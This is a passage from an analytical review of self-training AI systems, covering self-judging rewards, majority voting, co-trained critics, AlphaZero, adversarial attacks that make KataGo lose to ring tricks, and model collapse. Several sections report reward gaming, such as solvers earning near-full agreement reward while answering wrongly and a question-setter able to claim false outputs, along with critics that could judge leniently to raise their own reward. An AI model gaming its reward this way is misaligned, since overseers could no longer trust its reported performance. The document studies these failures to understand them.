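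Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and nothing inside the system shows how much of the judge's preference for long answers the observer would share. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a judging prompt much like the one Lambert reproduces, with an instruction to ignore length. The instruction is easy to add, but testing how well it works requires independent judgements.

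A judge's preference for its own answers matters most when it compares them with those from another source. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes all the candidates, so an equal bonus for each would not affect their ranking. A preference for familiar phrasing would still matter, because some candidates are more typical of the model than others, and over many rounds it would favour the most typical ones.

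The survey describes a similar pattern in a study of how models revise literary translations, which covered nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on faithfulness to the original, and it moved the text towards the reviser's own habits. A judge that weights fluency heavily would score all of these changes as improvements.

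DeVilling's *The Mirror Loop* (2025) ran ten rounds of self-critique with models from three providers on four kinds of task. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds, as the models increasingly just reworded their earlier answers. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the revisions add more new information again.

Judges can also be too generous. In SoundnessBench, another test in the survey, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had scored, and all twelve were too optimistic. If a judge adds one point to every score, its rankings stay the same, so a method that trains on pairs is unaffected. But a system that trains on every answer scoring above 7 will also train on answers that deserve just over 6.

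### Why writer and judge make the same mistakes

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the law requires employers to respond to a request for a pay rise within fourteen days. The parameters that lead it to include this claim in its advice also make the claim look correct when the model judges that advice. The model then gives the advice a high score, perhaps higher than it would give advice without the claim, because the advice seems precise.

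A simple calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose the writer is wrong about a share p of its claims, and the judge is mistaken about the same share, so that it accepts false claims and rejects true ones there. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the probability that the judge accepts a false claim is

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation of mistakes | False claims the judge accepts | False claims among all those accepted |
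|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

The judge is right about 90% of claims in every row, but it has no effect in the last row. A judge's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps a particular writer.

Sharing weights doesn't make the correlation 1. A model that failed to answer the second half of a question may well detect the omission on rereading, and experiments by Song and colleagues found real gains from this sort of checking on some tasks. Using a separate model doesn't reduce the correlation to zero either, since most models learned from much the same text. But shared weights have a further effect during training. Each time the model earns a reward for the fourteen-day rule, the update makes it more likely to write the rule and probably more likely to approve the rule as a judge. A frozen judge would make the same mistake, but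 training wouldn't reinforce it.

### Rewards for confident mistakes

Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and say that it reinforces the errors a model is most sure about. As evidence, they cite *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). That paper is about mathematics, because measuring the error in a reward requires knowing the right answers.

The measure is the average gap between the reward each solution received and the correct reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, of sixteen solutions, ten give the same wrong answer, four give the right one and two give another wrong one. Majority vote gives the ten wrong solutions 1 instead of 0 and the four right ones 0 instead of 1, so the average error is 14/16, or 0.88. If the ten had been right, the error would have been zero. A softer reward gives each solution the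 fraction of solutions that share its answer, so the ten wrong ones get 0.63 each and the four right ones 0.25. The error falls to 0.59, but the most common wrong answer still gets the highest reward.

By definition, then, rewards based on votes are too high for confident mistakes. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues started with correct rewards for arithmetic problems and introduced errors of their choosing. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers too much did more damage than rewarding right answers too little. Too little reward weakens the push towards the right answer, whereas too much also pushes the model towards a wrong one.

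They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The table gives the model's average results on six sets of competition problems, all scored against known answers.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of a single answer | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
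| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model's own verdict as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two copies of the model, combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The model that judged its own work lost about half its accuracy. Confidence can't fully explain the loss, because the judge's rewards were less closely tied to the model's confidence overall than the votes were, although the tie could still be strong for wrong answers. An overly generous judge would also fit the result.

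The survey's statement is reasonable, but the clearest measurements behind it concern votes on mathematics problems, and nobody has a comparable answer key for essays. I would be surprised if self-judging were safer for essays, since a judge of mathematics at least has a definite question to answer. *DE-Venus* (2026) gives a similar warning about self-certainty and other confidence rewards.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. They train two copies of the model on different questions, pool the copies' solutions and base the reward on the combined answers. When the copies disagree, they give less weight to the leading answer. At the end, they merge the copies into a single model. A closed system could use this method, but it only helps with mistakes that the copies do not share, and it requires answers that a program can match with one another.

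### Training the critic alongside the agent

Many people would reply that the critic should learn too. The agent's mistakes change as it improves, so a critic that was useful at first may keep warning about faults the agent no longer has. Two experiments from 2026 tested this idea. In both, the critic gives advice, and something other than the critic determines whether the advice worked.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, used two models that started from the same weights. The agent attempts a task and an external reward model scores the attempt. The critic sees both the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques. The agent tries again with each critique, and the same external source scores the new attempts. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

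ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1)/(1 − s₁ + 0.1)).

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for raising it from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula therefore encourages the critic to look for small faults in a nearly perfect attempt.

The tasks were shopping on a simulated website, doing household chores in a text-based world, running simulated science experiments and answering questions by searching. The scores below are for a model with 4 billion parameters.

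| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Agent with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Agent and critic together | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

On average, a frozen critic was slightly worse than none. Li and colleagues attribute this to the critic going out of date, and they did find that the agent's typical failures changed during training. But if they froze the critic at the start, as their description suggests, it had never learned to give useful advice on these tasks. The comparison then could not separate the effect of an outdated critic from that of an untrained one.

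*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates these better. Its system answers questions by searching through documents, and one model acts as both the searching agent and the critic. During a search, the agent can ask for feedback. The model then switches to the critic role, writes advice, and resumes the search as the agent.

The initial training data came from a stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, which found the first serious error in each of a set of failed searches, wrote feedback and completed the search. Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the completed searches that reached the correct answer. Training then alternated between the model's two roles, agent and critic, for five rounds. The agent was rewarded for correct final answers. To train the critic, the researchers paired a successful search with a failed one that had been similar up to the request for feedback, and taught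 the model to prefer the advice from the successful search. This method is imperfect because a search can succeed despite useless advice.

On the questions most like the training data, the starting model scored 67.7, an average of two measures of how well its answers matched the known ones. Training only the critic raised the score to 71.3. Training only the agent raised it to a peak of 84.2, and it ended at 83.6. Alternating between training the two raised it to 86.6. Across all seven sets of questions, six of which were unlike the training data, exact matches rose from 49.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 52.5%.

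Liu and colleagues also paired agents and critics from different rounds. From the third round on, each agent did best with the critic from its own round, and the final critic was not the best one for earlier agents. This is much better evidence that advice goes out of date, since a critic that had merely become stronger should have helped every agent. With the starting model as critic, the final agent scored 83.6, the same final score as the run that trained only the agent. The last three points therefore seem to come from the newer advice. The focus of the advice also changed sensibly, from misread search results in the early rounds to repeated queries in the late ones.

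The gains in both experiments are credible because the tests did not depend on a model's opinion of its own work. The search test compared the model's answers with known answers, and the shopping simulator checked whether the purchase had the right features. The critics also depended on this kind of scoring throughout their training. A closed system could contain such scoring rules and known answers if people had put them there beforehand, but they exist only for tasks that somebody can score, which do not include giving advice on asking for a pay rise.

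The experiments support letting a critic revise its advice while a separate standard measures whether the advice helped. Neither tested a critic whose own verdict is the reward. Such a critic would always be up to date, but it could raise its reward by judging more leniently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a biased external score would mislead both of their models, but they suggest combining the scoring and the critique in a single model as a natural next step. That would simplify the system, but if the score changed along with the critique, the critic would be judging whether its own advice helped.

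## Experiments in self-play and self-set tasks

A program that learns a board game by playing against itself gets its reward from the rules, so the reward cannot drift as it can when a model grades its own essays. If the observer only wants the program to win, the internal reward for each game also measures what the observer wants.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A tree search, guided by p and v, then explores possible continuations and returns its own move probabilities π, which are normally better than p. AlphaZero uses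 π to choose the moves for both players. At the end, the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the estimate v towards the actual result z. An estimate of 0.2 before a win contributes 0.64 to the loss. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. Only z comes from the rules. AlphaZero generates the search probabilities itself, using v, so a position that v misjudges can mislead the search too. The error is corrected only if self-play reaches such positions and the games turn out differently from the estimate.

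AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It also won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo.

The self-play reward could not have shown this progress, because one player's win is the other's loss and the average reward is zero at every skill level. Silver and colleagues measured progress by playing different versions against each other and against other programs. An observer who wants a program that can beat any opponent also cares about games against opponents it never meets in self-play, even though the rules would score those games correctly.

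### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for opponents that could beat it. They froze KataGo's network and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

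The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game in a loss under the rules KataGo had trained on. The researchers then blocked premature passes and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

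This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move (visits measure the amount of search), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a decisive advantage.

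The rules would have scored every one of these defeats correctly, so the reward was not at fault. The more likely problem is that two copies of KataGo seldom steered each other into positions where such a ring was in danger, so training seldom corrected KataGo's judgement of those positions. A later change to its training supports this explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way, without changing the reward or supplying the right moves. A network from May 2023 lost none of 50 games to the original adversary.

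### Attempts at repair

The original adversary could no longer win, but after further training against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against the same May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three more thorough repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first, KataGo's developers had it continue to practice on ring positions and kept adding new examples. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which is built from local pattern detectors, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three resulting systems.

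| Defended program | Successful attack | Visits per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Luring it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A long ring, from a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

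The repairs made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when its opponent had 4,096 visits. But all the repaired programs still made mistakes that people easily avoid. Human players see the various rings as much the same problem, but a network that had learned to handle one could still fail on another.

Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. A program may have little reason to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and thinks the same way. They haven't shown this directly, and their transformer was only one alternative design.

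The nine-round method needs no outside information during training, because the rules are enough to score the adversary's games too. A closed system could therefore contain its own adversary. The obstacle was the amount of computing required, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues thought that attacks requiring less computing, or a varied population of opponents, might eventually cover enough of the possibilities. Their results apply to the programs of mid-2024 and do not rule out a later fix.

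### Models that write their own questions

A Go program generates new positions as it plays, but a language model that practises reasoning needs a supply of questions. In several recent systems, one model writes the questions and another answers them, or a single model does both. The model writing the questions needs a reward that favours useful ones. It would write trivial questions if rewarded more for easier ones, but a higher reward for difficulty might lead it to write questions that have no answer.

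Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a code interpreter to settle the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, built a version in which the question-setter writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. For example, the program might reverse a word and remove the first letter of the result. Given "stone", the interpreter returns "nots". In this version the rewards are

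solver: 1 if the prediction matches the interpreter's output, otherwise 0;

question-setter: 1 − (the share of eight test attempts that are correct).

If two of the eight attempts give "nots", the question-setter earns 0.75. It earns 1 if none of them do, so the system needs some protection against programs with no definite output. A filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training data only if it runs successfully and gives the same output both times.

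R-Zero, which another team introduced in 2025, has no interpreter. The solver's most frequent answer to each question becomes the label, and the solver earns the majority-vote reward. Let a be the share of answers that agree with the label. The question-setter's reward is

max(0, 1 − 2|a − ½| − λ × (share of the batch that consists of similar questions)),

where λ sets the penalty for repetition. Leaving that penalty aside, a question on which four of eight answers agree earns 1, one on which six agree earns 0.5, and one on which all agree earns nothing. The system also discards questions whose agreement is too far from one half.

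The question-setter is meant to find questions that the solver gets right about half the time, but its reward measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. A question with two reasonable interpretations may also split the answers evenly and earn the full reward. Since only about half the attempts then support the label, the question-setter is rewarded for the questions on which a majority vote is least reliable. With the interpreter, a hard question still gets a correct label.

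### Fifteen rounds of self-training

The formulas for R-Zero above follow the restatement in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that attacked KataGo). The paper also tracks Qwen3-4B-Base through 15 rounds of self-training. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems kept out of training peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15.

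The paper's main text identifies this run as R-Zero, but its appendices describe it as a plain loop that the researchers built, which checked answers against the true ones. The appendices list R-Zero as a separate run, which peaked at 48.7% on the same test in round 9 and ended at 44.3%. If the appendices are right, wrong votes cannot have caused this run's steeper fall, because the plain loop did not reward them.

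Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model producing a narrower range of solutions. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems at several points in the run. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems the model solved at least once fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. So the model was losing methods that worked, as well as using them less reliably.

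Four common warning signals fluctuated without any clear change as accuracy fell: the variation in rewards, the spread of the model's token probabilities, the share of distinct word sequences in its output, and the dissimilarity between its outputs. The variety of solution methods, however, fell by over a third after the peak. Because measuring this variety requires no true answers, it might have confirmed the decline from inside the system, but it gave no clear warning beforehand.

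### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues propose to watch how much each round's training text differs from that of the round before. After round t − 1, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score the texts of both rounds. Let ℓ be the small model's average next-token loss on a round's texts. The "learnable information gain" of round t is

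Cₜ = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1).

If the old text scores 1.20 and the new text 1.32, the gain is 0.12. Subtracting the old score removes the difficulty that the small model has with any text of this kind. If the small model fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal

KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁),

where pₜ is the distribution of texts in round t and H is entropy.

Because of the second part of this formula, narrowing doesn't count as new information. Suppose two solutions are equally common in one round, and one of them makes up 90% of the next. The model has changed considerably, with a KL divergence of 0.37, but only by repeating a solution it already wrote. Entropy also falls by 0.37, so the gain is zero.

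Training stops once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In the plain loop, the gain dropped to about zero in round 3, so training stopped at round 4, at the peak. Wang and colleagues applied this stopping rule to six self-training methods, three of which appear here.

| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy at round 15 | Accuracy where the rule stops (round) |
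|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% | 47.2% (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) |
| Average of all six | 47.2% | 39.0% | 46.3% |

A closed system could use this rule, because the rule compares the system's own texts and needs no true answers. But it doesn't measure correctness. If the question-setter began to produce varied nonsense, the small model would predict it poorly and the gain would rise. A positive gain also doesn't mean that the system has learned anything about the outside world. The data-processing inequality rules that out for a loop that learns only from itself. The rule is best understood as a detector of repetition, and it worked in these runs because repetition came before the decline.

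It also depends on a suitable comparison. When the researchers switched a run from mathematics to programming, the warning from a small model trained on the mathematics came two rounds after the peak. With a small model retrained on the first round of programming, the warning came one round before the peak.

The complete method also gives more weight to texts that the small model predicts unusually poorly. The average score on seven mathematics tests was 50.2 with neither component, 52.5 with the stopping rule alone and 53.6 with both, so the stopping rule contributed more than the weighting.

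### Filtering the questions or correcting the reward

Designers of a self-training system can control which questions enter the training data and how the system scores the answers. Pu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two choices. They used the Python task and a simpler one in a language with 15 operators, where every valid expression outputs exactly one whole number.

In both tasks, the solver earned either the true reward or an agreement reward. Under the agreement reward, if 12 of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of the 12 earned 0.75. The question-setter's reward depended on how often the solver failed. Failure was judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the question-setter claimed. In the second version, the question-setter could earn the full reward by claiming a false output. The filter was either on or off. When it was off, any response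 the system could read as a task entered the training data.

| Question-setter judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
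| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Every run with the filter improved on both tasks, including those in which the solver never learned the true answers. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, including those with a true reward for the solver. The question-setter had begun to write programs whose output depends on chance details of how the computer runs them, such as the order in which Python prints a set of words, which may change each time. The interpreter's output is correct for a single execution, but the solver cannot predict it and so learns nothing useful from the reward.

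Within about 200 steps on the Python task, solvers rewarded for agreement were earning almost the full reward while getting almost every answer wrong. Once all 16 attempts agree, they receive equal rewards, which provide no training signal.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable and that no reward can do so without one. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because solvers with true feedback in the simple language stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter. Valid expressions in that language could not have ambiguous outputs, so correct rewards prevented collapse, though they brought little or no improvement. Pu and colleagues tested the first conclusion only in runs of at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote runs took longer than that to collapse. The filter also relies on the interpreter, so even the system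 with two self-made rewards did not depend entirely on the model's judgement.

### Better questions and faster collapse

The Python task produced a seemingly counterintuitive result when the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. Training collapsed in fewer steps with a question-setter that received true feedback than with one that relied on its own claims, and both runs ended with almost no correct answers.

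Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that true feedback led the question-setter to write clean, well-formed programs. The solver's attempts could most easily agree on an answer for such programs, and the agreement reward did not require that answer to be right.

This may be part of the cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's other claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. I would add a simpler reason. A question-setter judged by true outputs is rewarded more for questions that the solver gets wrong, so it steers training towards the solver's mistakes. The solver is rewarded for agreement and gets no true feedback to correct those mistakes, so it learns to make them consistently.

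Neither explanation fully accounts for the run with the same two rewards and the filter on, which reached 67%. The evidence for the effect also comes from a comparison of two runs, and there is little support for it in the simple language, where the run with a truthfully informed question-setter finished at 38%, well above the 18% of its counterpart.

### Small leaks and a shortage of new questions

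A real filter will sometimes make mistakes. To simulate this, Pu and colleagues let each program that failed the check into the training data with a set probability. They used the Python system in which neither role had a true reward.

At a leak probability of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training questions jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test questions of the same kind barely changed at that level and was still 65% at a leak probability of 20%, but it fell to 0.4% at 40%. Even then, the average over several kinds of test remained slightly above its starting level, so the average alone would not have revealed the collapse. A closed system that contains the interpreter could detect the problem earlier by calculating the gap on its own training questions.

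Training may also tolerate small leaks less reliably than these figures suggest. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, test accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% when the filter stayed strict throughout.

Even with a strict filter, the solver stopped improving after about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly on stored questions. The system had correct answers available but was running out of suitable questions. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the question-setter's outputs entered the training data, and relaxing the filter did not supply more useful questions.

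### Many games and a critic to choose them

Schaul proposes using language games to broaden a closed system's experience. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an interaction in which one or more players read and write language and each receives a numerical score at the end. Debates and negotiations can take this form, as can the exchange between question-setter and solver in Absolute Zero. He regards any interactive way of generating data with usable feedback as a language game, so the definition is too broad to help designers predict which games will work.

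The proposal is to use many narrow games instead of one general one. It is hard to write a score for good reasoning overall, but much easier to write one for finding the error in a proof or reaching a deal within a budget. Variety among the games and the players' strategies should also help with coverage. A "meta-critic" decides which games the agent should play.

Schaul argues that this critic can be less precise than one that judges every answer, because it only has to decide whether a game does more good than harm. A negotiation game might sometimes reward bluffing and still be worth keeping if it mostly teaches the agent to understand what the other side wants. The critic can also judge the results after the agent has played the game for a while. He thinks it may be much easier to notice bad behaviour after it appears than to design a game that prevents it.

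The filter in Pu and colleagues' experiments gives this argument some support. It screened whole tasks, not the solver's answers, yet it kept training stable when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. However, the filter was a fixed test with a definite result, and a meta-critic would have to do much more.

KataGo shows the risk of judging self-play afterwards by its results. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no one who had previously exploited the weaknesses they found. A critic that looked at KataGo's results against ordinary opponents would have fully approved of self-play. It would have needed results against an opponent that exploited those weaknesses to notice the problem.

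The meta-critic also needs a standard for judging whether a game has helped. Schaul suggests that a stored set of test tasks could guide the choice of games if it represents what the observer cares about. Such a set would itself be a proxy, and the system could come to favour games that help with those particular tasks.

The difficulty grows if the agent invents games as well as choosing among them. Since a game's rules can be written as code, a language model could produce variations on existing games and eventually new ones. Schaul concedes that inventing and choosing games lacks the well-defined feedback that each individual game has. Learning progress, the rate at which the agent's score in a game improves, could serve as that feedback, but he leaves open whether it would preserve either coverage or agreement with the observer. Majority voting gives a reason for doubt, since a critic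 based on learning progress would favor majority voting even while the model was becoming consistently wrong.

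## Experiments that add outside checks

Adding a little outside information to a closed system can show what the system loses without it. A small amount can be enough, but much depends on whether the information keeps arriving and whether it is relevant to the errors the model actually makes.

### How small the outside share can be

Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each round's distribution of outputs is a weighted average of the true distribution P and the model's current distribution Q:

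Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Here αₜ is the outside share in round t. Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that is left is therefore

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₜ).

In a closed system every share is zero, so the whole error remains. Any fixed share above zero eventually removes it, and a share that shrinks towards zero can too. With αₛ = 1/(s+1), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/(t+1), which approaches zero. With αₛ = 1/(s+1)², the product is (t+2)/(2t+2), which never falls below one half.

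| Outside share in round s | Error left after 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | After 999 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% in every round | 91% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/(s+1) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(s+1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

Suppose a model starts by giving a probability of 30% to an event whose true frequency is 10%. Under the last schedule, its estimate will approach 20% but get no closer to 10%, however long it trains. The schedules give different results because the sum of the shares 1/(s+1) grows without limit, though slowly, whereas the sum of the shares 1/(s+1)² stays below 0.65.

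Real training uses a finite number of samples, which adds noise in every round. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes if, in addition, the number of outside samples per round, αₜNₜ, grows without limit, where Nₜ is the total number of samples in round t. This number can grow even while the outside share shrinks. In their example, a round with a 1% outside share has 10,000 samples, 100 of them from outside, and a round with a 0.1% share has a million samples, 1,000 of them from outside.

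The model optimistically assumes that the outside data are correct and that training reproduces the mixture exactly. It also leaves out information that does not come as a share of the samples. For example, a proof checker can correct an AI system even when a machine wrote all of its training text.

### Three loops with the same starting evidence

Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the outside information arrived one digit at a time. Each of 48 hidden rules generated a sequence of zeros and ones. The learner started with the first eight digits and a list of 11,250 possible rules that included the right one. It then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds.

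In the closed loop, the learner's currently preferred rule supplied the new digit. In the other two loops, the true rule supplied it. One loop chose the digit's position at random, and the other chose the position where the learner's leading candidates were most evenly split.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Rules identified exactly | Average rounds needed (15 if never) |
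|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's preferred rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.69 |
| True rule, random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.25 |
| True rule, most disputed position | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.04 |

The closed learner predicted little better than a coin toss, which would be 50% accurate. Yet in all three loops, the learner's preferred rule always fitted all the evidence the learner had accepted. The closed loop guarantees this fit because any digit the preferred rule supplies agrees with that rule. If such a digit contradicts the true rule, the learner discards the true rule as refuted.

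So few outside digits were enough because the task was well suited to checking. If each digit halved the list of candidate rules, the first eight would leave about 44, and five or six more would leave one, which is close to what the best loop needed. The checks were also always correct. A learner whose list did not contain the true rule could learn only that all its candidates were false, however many correct digits it collected.

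### Model collapse and keeping the original data

Language models have no such list, and the usual worry about training them on generated text is model collapse, a lasting decline over generations of models that learn from one another's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account. Rare content is especially vulnerable because it can drop out of the training data by chance, and a model that wasn't trained on it can't restore it. If a fact appears in one text in a thousand, and each generation trains on 1,000 texts written by the last, there is a 37% chance that the next training set omits the fact.

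Much depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose each generation estimates an average from its training set and then generates n new samples around that estimate. Call the variance of the first estimate's error, from n real samples, one unit. If every generation trains only on the newest samples, each adds another unit, and the variance after t generations is t. If every generation also keeps all the earlier samples, the newest ones make up only 1/t of the set and move the estimate only 1/t as far. The variance is then

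1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations the variance is 100 with replacement and 1.63 with accumulation.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) considers accumulation the more realistic procedure. In accumulation, each model trains on the original data and everything generated since, without telling them apart. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that this avoids collapse rather than just delaying it, even though the real data's share of the training set falls towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) therefore objects to the idea that collapse is inevitable unless real data keep a fixed minimum share. Keeping a fixed share is enough to prevent collapse, but it isn't necessary.

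In Zenil and colleagues' model, a share of real data that falls roughly as 1/t removed the initial error entirely, whereas here the variance ends up 64% larger than it began. Their model draws new samples from the true distribution in every round, but a system that accumulates data reuses the one real sample it started with. Keeping that sample stops the estimate from drifting away, but it cannot make later generations more accurate about the world than the first, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

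*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share vanishes, and that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. This appears to contradict the hopeful results, but the paper compares training sets of equal size, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. If a tenth of the examples come from a source whose average is off by 1, the estimated average will be off by 0.1 no matter how many examples there are. This error is a permanent loss compared with using real data alone, but it need not grow from one generation to the next.

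*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies training that picks the parameters that make the data most probable. It shows that accumulation protects sufficiently well-behaved models from collapse, but that some models collapse severely despite it.

Some loops become more orderly with repetition. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners pass on a language and can settle on a regular, structured version of it. These networks are far simpler than language models. The example is also favourable because no outside fact determines which language is correct, whereas beliefs about medicine could become just as regular and still be false.

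### Repeated self-critique

Even without any training, a model's revisions can become repetitive within a single conversation, as they did in DeVilling's *Mirror Loop* experiment. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Half of the 144 revision sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation or fact-check.

The reported 55% fall in new information is really a fall in edit distance, roughly the share of the text that changes from one version to the next. Without a check, that share fell from 19% in the first two rounds to 9% in the sixth and seventh. It fell 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check, the share rose from 15% before the check to 19% just after.

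Edit distance is a poor measure of learning, because a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. Accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks is more informative. It stayed level or fell slightly over the unchecked rounds, so the models were not simply settling on correct answers. The rebound in edit distance after the check is also weak evidence of greater accuracy, because a model that receives a new fact will probably rewrite its text whether or not the answer improves.

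DeVilling interprets the decline as a structural limit on self-correction. Results from three small models from 2024 cannot establish such a limit, and Gemini was still changing a sixth of its text in the later rounds.

### What users notice and judges miss

A reader who objects to a model's answer provides a check that the model may be unable to make for itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such objections add. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, on subjects such as software and mathematics, and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, plant an error in each answer in four different ways. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a user's comment explaining each fix. It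 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the comment and once without.

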